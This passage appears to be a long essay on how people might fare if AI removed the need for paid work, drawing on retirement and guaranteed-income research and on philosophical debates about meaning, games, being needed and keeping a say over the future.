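Retirement is a better test of the norm, because it changes what others expect of unemployed people but hardly changes how those people spend their days. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014), in *Changing Identity*, followed people in Germany into retirement. People who had jobs were about as satisfied after retiring as before, while long-term unemployed people became substantially more satisfied.

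When unemployed people retired, their satisfaction rose by around 0.3 points out of 10, about twice the boost from marrying, according to Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014). The gain was larger for men, for whom the norm to work is probably stronger. Hetschko and colleagues report that it was also larger among people who retired because of circumstances outside their control, so people probably didn't just retire when their lives were already improving.

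The three economists explain the gain through identity. In their account, unemployed people of 60 are failing to do what society expects, and they no longer are once they retire. But retirement also ends a humiliating search for work, and often replaces an uncertain benefit with a secure pension. People may also feel better once they can stop hoping for a job. These explanations are hard to tell apart, but they lead to a similar forecast. After the transition, people with a guaranteed income would not have to apply for jobs, worry about their benefits or explain to their neighbours why they don't work.

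It is unclear how much of the harm that would remove. On VoxEU, Hetschko and colleagues wrote that retirement restored satisfaction to its level before the last spell of unemployment, so lost identity seemed to account for most of the long-term psychological harm. In a poster about the same research, they claimed only that lost identity explains the harm "at least to some extent". The weaker claim seems safer, because a gain of 0.3 points is less than half of a *d* of 0.7 and less than a third of a *d* of 1. The gain could still offset most of the harm for this group if people who lose their jobs late in life suffer less than younger people do.

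People also regard pensioners as having done their share, but they would not see a 25-year-old after the transition that way. A society might excuse everyone from working and still reserve its admiration for people who had once been useful.

### Pleasant days and disappointing lives

The daily diaries that Knabe and colleagues collected also favour the norm explanation, at least for Germany. If empty days were the main problem, unemployed people should have felt worse than employees during the day, but their mood was about the same. They seem to have been unhappy with their lives as a whole rather than with how they spent their days.

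But the two effects that cancelled out in those diaries might not both persist if nobody had to work. Free time raised unemployed people's mood, but they felt worse than employees during the same activities. Shame or worry about money could easily spoil a walk or a meal in this way. If those feelings disappeared, people would keep the benefit of the free time without the lower mood. If the lower mood came from not being needed, it might remain, and their days would be no better than an employee's today.

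The refugees showed nearly the reverse pattern. Compared with cash alone, a job hardly affected how satisfied they were but made them much less depressed. The unemployed Germans had comfortable homes, friends nearby and things to do, whereas the refugees had very few ways to spend their time. So the latent functions of work may matter most to people who have nothing else to provide them. The translator would be closer to the unemployed Germans than to the refugees if abundance comes with clubs, courses and other places to go.

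### If nobody has to work

These figures give a rough estimate of the effect on life satisfaction. Suppose everyone becomes eight times richer, *b* is 0.40, and comparison with others accounts for between a sixth and a half of it. Comparison adds nothing when everyone gains equally, so satisfaction rises by about 0.4 to 0.7 points. Being out of work lowers satisfaction by 0.7 to 1 point today. If the end of the norm removes 0.3 points of this loss, as it seems to for Germans who retire, the remaining loss would be 0.4 to 0.7 points, about the same size as the gain.

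This tie deserves little weight. The estimates of *d* probably still include some fear of poverty. A secure income would remove that fear and leave people better off on balance. The figure of 0.3 comes from older people with a career behind them, and the loss might be larger for a young person. If the gains went mostly to a few people, the others might lose their work and receive little in return.

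How people receive their income could also affect the result. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), also by Kasy and Lehner, argues that universal benefits avoid the stigma of ordinary welfare, because getting them does not suggest that a person has failed. If payments went only to people who had lost their jobs to AI, recipients would probably still feel much as unemployed people do now.

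The order in which people lose their jobs matters too. The norm of working can only fade once many people are out of work, so the first translators to lose their jobs may suffer nearly the full harm of unemployment while their neighbours are still employed. Clark's results suggest that having an unemployed partner or housemate would help. But someone who is the only unemployed person in their family might be miserable during the transition, even if their grandchildren, who never expect to have a job, are content.

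## How do people fare when they do not need to work?

Retired people live without paid work, and hardly anyone blames them for it. Hetschko and colleagues found that Germans who retired from a job were about as satisfied after retiring as before, so people do not always need a job to be content. Researchers had long regarded retirement as a crisis for older workers, according to *Continuity in Well-Being in the Transition to Retirement*.

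### Retirement and a sense of purpose

Retirement could leave people satisfied but aimless, and older studies found that retired people see less purpose in their lives. But people often retire because they have fallen ill or lost a husband or wife, which can itself lower their sense of purpose. In *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life*, Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans (2021) addressed this problem by using the ages at which Americans can claim a state pension. They followed 8,113 people between 2006 and 2016, measuring purpose with a questionnaire that included statements such as "My daily activities often seem trivial and unimportant to me".

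People do not suddenly fall ill at 62, but many retire then, because it is the first age at which they can draw a pension. Reaching 62 made people 17 percentage points more likely to be retired, and reaching the full pension age, between 65 and 67, added another 10. The effect of retiring can then be estimated from what happens at those ages:

effect of retiring = jump in purpose at the pension age / jump in the share of people retired

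For example, if people's average sense of purpose rose by 0.05 SD at an age when an extra 17% of people retired, retiring would have raised those people's sense of purpose by about 0.3 SD.

In a comparison that adjusted for age, retired people scored 0.21 SD lower on purpose than people still at work. Comparing each person with themselves at different times reduced the gap to 0.08 SD. But when Yemiscigil and colleagues used the ages at which people become eligible for pensions to estimate the effect of retiring, they found that it raised purpose by 0.32 SD, with a plausible range of 0.07 to 0.57. This method assumes that reaching these ages affects purpose only through retirement, which is not quite certain because Americans also become eligible for public health insurance at 65.

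The result applies only to people who retire because they can now get a pension. Those who did so at 62 were 44% less likely than the whole sample to have been highly satisfied with their jobs, 36% less likely to have a degree and 48% less likely to have above-median earnings. Leaving a badly paid, unsatisfying job therefore seems to give people more purpose, though the study did not estimate the effect for low earners separately. It also provides little evidence about people who love their work and would have carried on past 62.

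The gain was 0.37 SD in the first four years of retirement and 0.20 SD in the next four, but the later figure is too uncertain to show whether the gain faded. The questions were more about having goals and a direction than about being useful to others, so a pensioner with a garden and plans to travel could score well without being needed.

Results for health are less consistent. OKDIARIO's *Retirement can leave people richer on paper and emptier in real life* reports a 2025 overview of 15 systematic reviews, which found that the effects of retirement varied widely. Retirees with more money and education often had better mental health and exercised more, while poorer retirees were more likely to decline. This need not contradict the finding about purpose, since poorer retirees may be less healthy than richer ones and still be better off than if they had stayed in a job they disliked.

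### Two trials of a guaranteed income

Two guaranteed income trials, one in Germany and one in the United States, gave younger adults similar sums for three years without requiring them to work, but the results were very different. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) reports how the German trial affected wellbeing, and *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) reports how it affected work. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes the American OpenResearch trial.

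| | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | €1,200 a month from spring 2021 | $1,000 a month from November 2020 |
| Recipients | 107 | 1,000 |
| Comparison group | 1,580 | 2,000, who got $50 a month |
| Who took part | Aged 21–40, living alone, 94% in paid work | Aged 21–40, on low incomes, 58% in paid work |
| Rise in household income | About 60% | About 40% |
| Share with a job | No detectable change | 3.9 percentage points lower |
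| Working hours | 1.3 fewer a week | 1–2 fewer a week |
| Wellbeing | Better for all three years and 18 months afterwards | Better in the first year only |

In Germany, the payments raised life satisfaction by 0.35 standard deviations, mental health by 0.31 and purpose in life by 0.25. Recipients felt more in control of their lives, spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends and gave an extra €89 a month to charity, relatives and friends. About 3% more of them enrolled in training or education. Their satisfaction with their income rose sharply at first, but half of that gain had disappeared by the end of the third year. The other gains were steadier, so people seem to have got used to the money more than to what they did with it.

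The purpose result is the least secure of the three. About half of the effect came from a decline in the comparison group, and the recipients started with a slightly lower sense of purpose. Without an adjustment for that difference, the effect is only weakly significant.

The American recipients worked less and used the extra time mainly for leisure. They did not spend noticeably more time with friends or children, or find better jobs. Their spells out of work lasted 8.6 months on average instead of 7.8. They were less stressed at first, but *Does Income Affect Health* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found no improvement in mental health after the first year. Its results were precise enough for Bohmann and colleagues to conclude that any lasting gain was below 0.03 SD, about a tenth of the German one.

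### Why did the Germans gain more?

The size of the payments cannot explain the difference. With a *b* of 0.40, the logarithmic formula predicts a rise in life satisfaction of about 0.10 SD for the Germans and 0.07 SD for the Americans. The Germans gained more than three times the predicted amount, while the Americans' gain disappeared.

Bohmann and colleagues put most weight on who controlled the money. The Germans lived alone when the trial began and could spend the money as they liked, whereas the average American recipient's household had three members. Someone who has to spend the money on their children has less chance to change their own life. This is plausible, but the German trial couldn't test it because all the participants lived alone at the start.

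They also suggest that some Americans lost the benefits of having a job. That effect must have been small. If being out of work lowers mental health by 0.51 SD, as in Paul and Moser's review, a 3.9-percentage-point fall in employment would lower the average by only 0.02 SD.

A better explanation may be that the Germans were more secure to begin with. They had health insurance and a stronger welfare state, nearly all had jobs, and on average they had savings. In the American trial, 57% of participants were parents and 32% had a disability, according to the Pathways to Work Evidence Clearinghouse. The Germans saved about €455 a month more than the comparison group, or roughly €16,000 over three years. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* (Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Americans spent most of their money and that the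 payments may not have improved their finances for long. The Germans may still have felt better 18 months later partly because they had money left.

The Germans were also unusual. They were chosen from more than two million people who had volunteered for a basic income trial, and about half of those selected supported the idea. The charity that paid them campaigns for basic income. They might have exaggerated how well they were doing to help the cause, but at the end they were no keener on basic income than the comparison group, and official records confirmed what they said about their work. The comparison group may also have been disappointed to miss out, but Bohmann and colleagues doubt that this matters much because that group's mental health did not decline.

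Other American trials had more encouraging results for mental health. In *Improvements in stress and sleep following 24-months of Guaranteed Income* (2026), Black women in Georgia who received payments slept better and felt less distressed than a comparison group after one year and after two. West and Castro (2023), in *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency*, also found less distress among 131 people in Stockton, California, who received $500 a month for two years. However, Bohmann and colleagues count this trial among those without a lasting improvement.

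However, small trials can be misleading. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) reviewed 30 randomised American trials that reported employment. On average, the payments raised the share of people with jobs by 0.8 percentage points, but in the four trials with at least 500 recipients, they lowered it by 3.2 points. In trials with a known drop-out rate, an average of 37% of participants dropped out, which can badly distort the results if those who leave differ from those who stay.

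### What three years of payments cannot show

Neither trial freed people from having to work. In Germany in 2021, €1,100 a month was slightly below the poverty line, so someone who quit their job and lived on the payment would have been nearly poor. Recipients also knew the money would stop after three years, when a gap in their career might count against them. The German recipients therefore kept working almost as much as before, and the trial mainly shows what extra security does for people who have jobs.

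The jobs may have been part of the reason they did well. Bohmann and colleagues think so, because cash does not provide the latent functions of work. In their brief for Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, Kasy and Lehner conclude that a basic income and a guaranteed job suit different people. Someone with friends, skills and a job may benefit most from the freedom that money brings, but a person who has been unemployed for years may also need somewhere to go each day.

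Paying a few people also leaves the lives of everyone around them unchanged. Part of the recipients' gain may have come from higher relative standing, which would vanish if everyone received the money. But their friends still worked on weekdays, and free time might be more enjoyable if everyone had it. The German team planned a study of group effects for 2026, according to UBIE's *Debunking the Social Hammock Myth*. Even if a whole town received a basic income, though, people in the surrounding places would still work.

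### Housewives and their machines

Housework changed for almost all American housewives in the middle of the twentieth century. Before they had appliances, Stevenson writes, women worked from dawn to dusk, washing clothes by hand, beating rugs outdoors and cooking from raw ingredients. Machines and processed food then replaced much of this work, but families came to expect whiter laundry and more elaborate meals. In 1965, mothers still spent more time on housework than mothers and fathers together spend today.

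Abundance may not automatically bring leisure, because people can fill the time a machine saves by doing the same job to a higher standard, even when nobody much needs the improvement. Stevenson expects AI to have this effect on office work at first, with more documents, shorter deadlines and more polish.

Betty Friedan wanted housewives to spend the time saved by appliances on education, civic life, creative work and, in many cases, paid jobs. She did not blame the appliances for their discontent. Women took up these pursuits over the following decades, and the share of American women in the labour force rose from under a third to 60% by the end of the century. Stevenson takes this as evidence that machines take away people's tasks long before society offers them new roles.

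The timing fits, but it is hard to say how much of the discontent came from the machines, because nobody measured how purposeful women felt before they had washing machines. Friedan's book grew out of a questionnaire to her former classmates at Smith, an elite women's college, and they had more reason than most to resent being kept out of the professions. Marinescu notes that women's satisfaction later fell among both working mothers and those at home, which suggests that a wider choice of roles does not reliably make people more satisfied.

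A more serious problem with treating this history as a precedent is that the main new role for women was paid work, which would be missing after the transition. The feminist writer Germaine Greer objected to that solution for a different reason, warning that women would exchange one narrow measure of their worth, a perfect house, for another, a successful career. If she was right, people would need to value each other for something other than work even if there were plenty of jobs. The housewives' experience suggests that such a change could take a generation, but it is not evidence that the change would happen.

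### Men outside the labour force

Many men have found it harder than women to find new roles. For generations, Stevenson writes, men earned respect through physical labour and a steady wage. As employers began to pay more for education and social skills, some men lost that standing, and too often they also withdrew from their lives as partners, fathers, neighbours and volunteers. In principle, a man could keep most of these roles without a job. This account is Stevenson's interpretation, and the causation could also run the other way, since a man whose marriage is failing may find it harder to keep a job.

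In *Where Have All the Workers Gone?* (2017), the American economist Alan Krueger reported survey evidence that men aged 25 to 54 who neither had a job nor were looking for one felt notably bad during the day and found little meaning in what they did. But nearly half of them took pain medication on any given day. Illness could explain both why they weren't working and why they were unhappy, so these findings are poor evidence about how healthy people with a good income would fare without work.

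Krueger's results for women are more useful here. On average, women outside the labour force reported about the same wellbeing as employed women, but those who gave a reason other than looking after their home or family reported notably low wellbeing. Having no job seems to matter less to people who have another accepted role. Again, though, many of the women who gave other reasons were probably ill or disabled.

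### People born rich

The evidence about heirs is poor, even though they might seem the best guide to abundance because they can live comfortably all their lives without working. Keynes's low opinion of the idle rich was only an impression, and the wealthy American women whom Susan Ostrander interviewed filled their days with committees and charity events. Both suggest that rich people look for something to do, but neither shows how satisfied they are compared with other people.

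A larger study asked more than 4,000 millionaires about their happiness. In *The Amount and Source of Millionaires' Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (2018), the psychologist Grant Donnelly and colleagues found that people who had earned their wealth were moderately happier than people who had inherited the same amount. Heirs may lack the satisfaction of having achieved something. But cheerful, energetic people may also be more likely to build a fortune, and many heirs have jobs, so the difference may not come from living without work. The study compared millionaires only with one another, so it does not show that heirs are unhappy.

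Earlier leisured classes are even harder to learn from. An aristocrat's leisure was a mark of rank because most people had to work, often as the aristocrat's servants. Even if machines did the servants' work for everyone, they could not give everyone an aristocrat's high rank.

### What helps people live well without work

People seem to fare better without work when they chose to leave it. The Americans who gained purpose by retiring had chosen to leave jobs that many of them disliked, while unemployed people usually lose their jobs against their will. But retirement also made long-term unemployed Germans more satisfied, even when they had not chosen to retire.

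Good health matters too, and differences in health make all these groups hard to compare. Many early retirees and men outside the labour force stopped working because they were ill. If AI greatly improves medicine, people after the transition could be healthier than either group, and today's figures would understate how well people could live without work.

Social contact also helps, although sociable people may already be happier. OKDIARIO describes a 2026 study of 296 retired people in which those with better experiences of retirement were more satisfied, partly because they took part in more social activities. This fits the Japanese finding that volunteering and community life matter more than income to people's sense of what makes life worth living.

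Free time is also worth more when other people have it at the same time. In 2014 the sociologists Cristobal Young and Chaeyoon Lim reported that Americans feel better at weekends than on weekdays, and that unemployed people show much the same pattern. Their friends and families are free at weekends, which probably explains much of the difference. The translator would have an advantage over today's unemployed, because if hardly anyone had a job, friends would be free on weekdays too.

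People without paid work also do better when others respect what they do instead. Stevenson wants societies to give more recognition to carers, mentors, coaches, volunteers and artists. Marinescu thinks people may also need incentives to take up such activities, just as wages now encourage them to work. A monthly payment provides neither recognition nor these incentives. Most of the roles Stevenson lists involve meeting another person's need. A volunteer who drives patients to hospital earns their gratitude because they would otherwise miss their appointments, and a driverless car could replace the volunteer as easily as a paid driver.

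## Can a life have purpose if nothing depends on what one does?

A volunteer driver replaced by a driverless car still has an income, friends and free time, but is no longer needed. Several philosophers think AI could make almost everything people do unnecessary in the same way, and that this would take much of the purpose out of life. One can set out their worry in four steps:

1. A purposeful life depends largely on achievement, which means bringing about something worthwhile through one's own effort.
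2. Effort counts as achievement only if it makes a difference. Without it, the worthwhile thing would not have happened, or would have turned out worse.
3. Once AI can do everything better than people at almost no cost, human effort will not make a difference to anything worthwhile.
4. People will therefore lose a main source of meaning.

Sharing AI's gains equally would not answer this argument, because it does not depend on money or rank. Making people happy would not answer it either, because someone could feel full of purpose and be mistaken, just as a person can feel loved by someone who is only pretending. Surveys measure how much meaning people see in their lives, but not whether they are right.

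John Danaher's "severance problem", the broken link between what people do and what happens in the world, is a version of the third step. In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher (2019) welcomes the end of paid work, which he considers "bad for most people most of the time", but he worries about automation in the rest of life. If machines took only the translator's job, the translator could still look for achievement in amateur science, charity or local politics. The severance problem arises when machines are better at those too.

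Danaher considers two responses. People could merge with machines to keep up with them, which he thinks is risky and less attractive than it first appears. Or they could put their efforts into "virtual" worlds that technology sustains for them. He prefers the second option, though he admits it looks like giving up at first glance.

### A loss worth grieving

In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas, describes having the same worry himself. About once a week, he has a fit of dread that everyone will lose their work. He grew up believing that making a discovery was one of the best things a person could do, but only one person can be first. Robert Falcon Scott was devastated when he reached the South Pole in 1912, a month after Roald Amundsen. AI might put every researcher in Scott's position by making the discoveries first.

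Lederman has come to think that being first does not matter in itself. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin and saved perhaps millions of lives. If it turned out that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years earlier, Fleming's life would be no worse, because he would still have relieved all that suffering.

This deals with the worry about being first, but not the worry about being needed. Lederman's alien never shared its penicillin. If it had landed in 1920 with a free supply for everyone, Fleming's discovery would have saved nobody, and AI would be much closer to an alien that shared.

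Lederman thinks that meeting other people's important needs is clearly good in itself, so the end of such work would be a real loss. But he denies that people would be worse off overall, because most work is unpleasant, and love, friendship and new kinds of art could more than make up for losing it. He also finds it narcissistic to regret the end of disease and hunger because it takes away one's chance to be a hero. This objection is a good reason not to keep people ill for the sake of doctors, but it doesn't show that doctors would lose nothing if disease ended.

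Lederman compares the loss of needed work to what he saw in Val Camonica, the Italian valley where his in-laws live. The local dialects have words for every stage of preparing chestnuts, and the path to the summer pastures has a different name every hundred yards. Young people now drive up too fast to use the names. Old people grieve for this way of life, but they don't want to return to a time when they could not be sure of a meal. Lederman expects to feel much the same about work. He could believe that his grandchildren's world was better and still not know how to be proud of a life in it.

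If he is right, the generation that lives through the transition would feel much of the pain. But the young people of Val Camonica moved to places where employers and customers needed them, so their example can't show how people would fare if nobody needed their work anywhere.

### When leisure loses its point too

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a "post-instrumental" world, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom separates two problems. "Shallow redundancy" means that people lose their jobs. Bostrom thinks a culture that taught people to enjoy hobbies, nature, conversation and the arts could largely solve this. "Deep redundancy" means that leisure activities lose their practical point too.

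The translator, for example, might fill the days by exercising and learning the piano. But tiny robots could condition the translator's muscles overnight, and an AI could put the ability to play directly into the translator's brain. Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life* quotes Bostrom's most uncomfortable example, bringing up children. If a machine were a more patient and skilful parent, people might slightly harm their children whenever they looked after them personally.

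Brain editing is far more speculative than AI that can do people's jobs, and Cuthbertson notes that this future could be years or millennia away. A milder version of the problem doesn't require brain editing. Someone who learns Italian to talk to people on holiday already has less reason to learn it if a cheap earpiece can translate.

Bostrom answers with "five rings of defence" against futility. The table gives an example and an obvious weakness for each. Several of the weaknesses come from Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*.

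| What could still have value | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Safe, lasting bliss | It can seem like cheating, however good it feels |
| Rich experience | Contemplating great art or scientific truths | It is passive, and in a very long life people might run out of new things to appreciate |
| Autotelic activity, which people do for its own sake | Walking the dog, then having a cup of tea | It is pleasant, but little is at stake |
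| Artificial purpose | Playing golf, or climbing Everest on foot | People choose the goal and can drop it |
| Ties to other people and traditions | Making a present by hand | Others may stop caring who made it |

In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom says that pleasure might be the most important single item on this list, and that people who look down on it might change their minds if they could try what future technology would offer. He also expects "quiet values", such as honouring ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape, to matter more once urgent needs no longer distract from them. He compares these values to stars, which are there all day but visible only after sunset.

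Artificial purpose might be fragile. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical in which scientists can predict from people's genes and training exactly how much they will be able to lift. Weightlifting would then hardly be a sport, because everyone would know the result in advance. Climbing Everest might also mean little if a machine would always catch a falling climber. Bostrom briefly suggests having areas without such help, where people can die, but someone would then have to decide whether to rescue a climber who changes their mind.

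Hammerton raises the more basic difficulty that, on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to produce something of value in the world, which is impossible if all human effort is redundant. Bostrom replies that people could instead love and appreciate the good things around them, and asks why that would not be enough. Hammerton points out that Bostrom neither defends this view against its rivals nor explains how to weigh a loss of meaning against great pleasure and beauty. Without a way to weigh them, we can't tell whether life in such a world would be better than life now.

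### A utopia of games

The fullest defence of artificial purpose is *The Grasshopper* (1978), a dialogue by the philosopher Bernard Suits. Suits sides with the grasshopper in Aesop's fable, who played all summer while the ant worked. In a passage that The Marginalian (2026) quotes, he argues that work is self-defeating. A prudent person gives up something good, such as leisure, only when necessary to get something better, such as survival, and tries to make as few of these sacrifices as possible. Perfect prudence would therefore leave no work to do, and the ant would have to learn to live like the grasshopper.

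Suits expects people in that position to play games. His definition of playing a game has three parts:

- a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole;
- rules that forbid the most efficient way of reaching it, such as carrying the ball there by hand;
- a willingness to accept those rules because they make the game possible.

A game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A farmer who leaves a free harvester in the barn and uses a scythe for the challenge is playing a game, but one who harvests by hand because machines are too expensive is not.

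In Suits's utopia, people can get anything they want by asking a machine, so anything difficult they do counts as a game. One character builds houses by hand, although he could order them by telepathy, because carpentry takes more skill. Suits concludes that games would fill utopia and that playing them is the ideal of existence.

But why would it be good to do something difficult that nobody needs? Hurka and Tasioulas, in *Games and the Good*, give different answers. Thomas Hurka thinks difficulty itself makes an achievement valuable, especially when people have to reach many smaller goals on the way to a larger one. He illustrates this with a simple sum. Each goal someone reaches is worth one unit, plus one more for every other goal they reached as a means to it. Seven unrelated goals are then worth seven units. But suppose that one main goal depends on two intermediate goals, and each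 of those depends on two simple ones:

7 + (2 × 3) + (4 × 1) = 17

The main goal is worth seven units because six other goals led to it, the two intermediate goals are worth three each, and the four simple ones are worth one each. The units are illustrative. The total doesn't depend on whether anyone needed the main goal. On this account, a machine that could do the job faster doesn't make the achievement less valuable.

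John Tasioulas thinks the main good in games is play rather than achievement. If he is right, friends who play cards badly every Friday have most of what makes games worth playing, and it matters even less that a machine could beat them. Hurka rejects Suits's claim that games are the highest good, because he thinks many other activities and states are comparably valuable.

Hurka also uses the philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which could give people the pleasure of any activity by stimulating their brains. They might think they were climbing Everest when they were not. Hurka believes such a life would be lacking mainly because it was cut off from reality. A real climber does not have this problem, since she is on the summit *because* she climbed.

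This exposes an ambiguity in the severance problem. Effort can "make a difference" by causing a result, or by causing a result that would not otherwise have happened. The climber could have taken a helicopter to the summit, but she climbed, so her effort still explains why she is there. Superior machines need not break this link between effort and result, and they take away only the feeling that if she didn't do it, nobody would.

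### Is a chosen obstacle a real need?

That feeling may be what people miss. If a golfer stays at home, nobody is worse off. One reader of Lederman's essay objected that most people can't find real meaning unless they accomplish something that matters beyond a game. Lederman replied that academics may be worse than others at finding meaning in hobbies, because they love their jobs so much. Neither offered much evidence, and the answer probably differs from person to person.

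Suits raises this difficulty himself near the end of his dialogue, where the Grasshopper fears that many people would not think life worth living if they were only playing games. They could lose the will to go on, or persuade themselves that the world still needed the houses they built by hand. Research Outreach (2020) describes how the scholar Deborah Vossen looks for a way to avoid both outcomes by taking up the Grasshopper's suggestion that "really magnificent games" might be enough.

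The scholar Christopher Yorke objects that nobody knows what those games would be, an objection Danaher discusses on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018). Building one's own house in utopia would be a game "by default", because a machine could do it, but Yorke thinks Suits also needs games that people design to be played. In his view, those games could not be immoral, depend on luck or have a known solution. Even chess might become boring for people with endless time to study it. Danaher thinks these standards are too strict, and the popularity of chess today supports him. A game can be fun for years before people master it, and a machine's solution is of little use to a player who can't follow it.

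Better games could prevent boredom, but they would not make anyone need the results. Suits and Hurka give good reasons to think people could still achieve things after the transition, so the second step of the argument is too strong. They do not show that people could still be useful. A translator who loved working out difficult sentences might keep almost everything they valued by translating purely for the challenge, but one who loved helping refugees talk to their doctors would not.

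### Being needed by someone in particular

Machines may never meet all human needs, because people sometimes need a particular person to do something. Bostrom gives the example of someone who wants another person to do something personally, where that other person cares about the wish. The second person then has a real purpose that no machine can fulfil for them.

This can sound contrived. Astral Codex Ten describes a scheme in which someone arranges to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest, so that the friend has a good reason to climb it. Everyday cases are more convincing because nobody invented the wishes in them to keep someone else busy. Wedding guests want to hear the best man's own words, even if an AI could write a funnier speech. A parent keeps a child's drawing even though a machine could draw a better one.

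The same may be true of looking after children. A robot might teach a girl to read sooner and never snap at her, but she may also want her own father to read to her. Lederman thinks the value of people helping each other could outweigh their doing it worse, at least when the needs are small. If the girl needed surgery, nobody would want her father to perform it. People would mostly be needed for jobs where who does the work matters more than doing it perfectly.

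Being needed in this way also depends on what other people want. If the translator's friends come to prefer talking to AI companions, the translator loses another way of being useful. Bostrom wonders whether the usual distaste for such companions is just a generational prejudice. This kind of purpose would also be unevenly spread. Someone with a large and affectionate family would have plenty of it, while a lonely person might have none, even if they were rich.

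### Understanding, worship and a small place in the world

Understanding something can be good even if someone or something else discovered it first, as with a proof found by a machine. Lederman cites a Buddhist text in which people free themselves from suffering by seeing that everything is impermanent. But he doubts that understanding alone would console him, since he was trained to produce knowledge and not just acquire it.

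People might also not understand what the machines were doing. Lederman shares the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter's fear that AI will be as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches. Today, even a minor scholar can feel part of humanity's effort to understand the world. That feeling would be hard to keep if no human could follow the important work.

Worship is harder to automate. A robot cannot fast on Yom Kippur on someone's behalf, and only a grandmother's descendants can keep their promise to her that the family will remember her. For a believer, a relationship with God may be the main purpose of life, and no machine makes it redundant. Astral Codex Ten raises the question of how people could pray if they had no unmet needs, or keep any sense of mystery if a superintelligence worked out which religion was true. But many prayers are thanks or praise rather than requests.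 A more serious limit is that people can't make themselves believe in God just because they want a purpose.

Some traditions question whether people should want a purpose so badly. Bayesian Investor's review *Deep Utopia* (2024) points out that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and argues that Bostrom should have given this more attention. It also suggests that Bostrom's question mainly reflects the concerns of academics in rich Western countries. Marinescu recalls the French writer Albert Camus's account of Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to push a boulder uphill forever, and who finds contentment by embracing his fate. A translator whom nobody needs could perhaps find contentment in the same way, but contentment is not the same as purpose, and many people would want more from life than Sisyphus had.

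A life can also have purpose without mattering to the whole world. Most people in history had no effect on science or on the fate of nations. A medieval shepherd's life was not pointless just because nobody outside the village ever heard of it. So it is hard to see why people's lives should become pointless once machines make all the great discoveries.

But the shepherd's family depended on the flock for food. People like the shepherd mattered to only a few others, but mattered a great deal to those few, often because of their work. After the transition, the translator could still have a small circle of family and neighbours like the shepherd's, but they would need the translator only for things like company, affection and shared memories, and no longer for food.

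### Decades of too much meaning?

In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, the American economist Tyler Cowen (2026) says people are worrying about the wrong problem. He predicts "a surfeit of meaning for quite a long time". He expects that people will have to rebuild every institution, from universities and film studios to governments, and that they could easily do it badly. The United States took about 40 years to make good use of electricity, and Cowen thinks AI will spread faster, but not in a year or two.

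Cowen doesn't expect mass unemployment either. He thinks many people will collect data for AI systems, take part in medical experiments or help other countries adopt the technology. He expects that young people will have to work especially hard to avoid falling behind. He also expects AI to bring more leisure eventually but, at 64, doubts that he will live to see it unless AI greatly lengthens his life.

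Cowen's forecast is a useful correction to the idea that everyone will soon be idle, but it depends on people still being needed to rebuild institutions. If AI could design better institutions and quickly put them in place, people would have much less to do. The forecast is about the decades before human effort becomes redundant, so it leaves open whether a life can have purpose after that.

Cowen also comes close to treating drama as meaning. A student who works late every night for fear of falling behind has a clear goal, but may not find the work worthwhile. Cowen expects people to feel exhausted. His audience worked at an AI company and would probably be closely involved in the rebuilding, while a translator who has lost most of their clients might spend the same decades watching other people do it.

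### Less capable, but not less important

A being has moral standing if its interests matter for their own sake, so that others should not harm it merely for convenience. This standing does not depend on ability. Newborn babies and people with severe dementia have it, although they can do very little, and a chess grandmaster's toothache is no more important than anyone else's. Some people may dread superior machines because they confuse moral standing with rank and assume that less capable beings matter less.

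However, people usually give animals less moral weight than humans, and often justify this by saying that animals can't reason or plan as humans do. If that is a good reason, AI that reasoned far better than humans might seem entitled to treat people the way people treat pigs.

One way to resist this conclusion is to say that the ability to reason matters only up to a certain level, and that everyone above it counts equally. Another is to say that a being counts because its life can go well or badly for it, whatever its abilities. This view implies that people should treat pigs much better. On both views, humans would count for as much as before, however clever machines became. Anyone who thinks moral standing keeps rising with ability would have to accept that geniuses already matter more than other people.

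AI systems might have moral standing too. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that some digital minds may have it because they are conscious or have other attributes. People might then have to share resources with them because they have interests of their own, not because they are more capable.

### Having a say over the future

People could keep their moral standing and live in great comfort but still lose control over what happens to them. Danaher fears that automation will turn people into "moral patients", who passively receive wellbeing and no longer bring about change.

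In an imaginary town, an AI decides where to build houses, what schools should teach and who may move in. It decides kindly and well. Everyone is rich, nobody ranks above anyone else, and people still have friends who need them. But the residents cannot change any of the AI's decisions, and this is a serious injury to them. A capable adult would suffer a similar injury if a guardian took over all their decisions, even if the guardian chose excellent doctors and investments, because the adult is entitled to run their own life.

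Having a say differs from having a high rank, because everyone can have an equal say. It also differs from being needed. One vote almost never changes the result of a national election, but someone who loses the right to vote has a serious complaint. So someone whose work makes no difference to anybody could still have a say in how their society develops.

People could have good reasons to want a say in decisions even if machines made better ones. It would be foolish to insist on deciding some questions, such as which drug works best, without the machines. But expertise can't settle whether a town should keep its old harbour or build a new one if the answer depends on what its people want to live with. A say also protects people. Without one, they stay comfortable only for as long as whoever controls the machines wants them to be. If a few owners had that control, everyone else could receive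 a generous income and still depend on the owners' goodwill.

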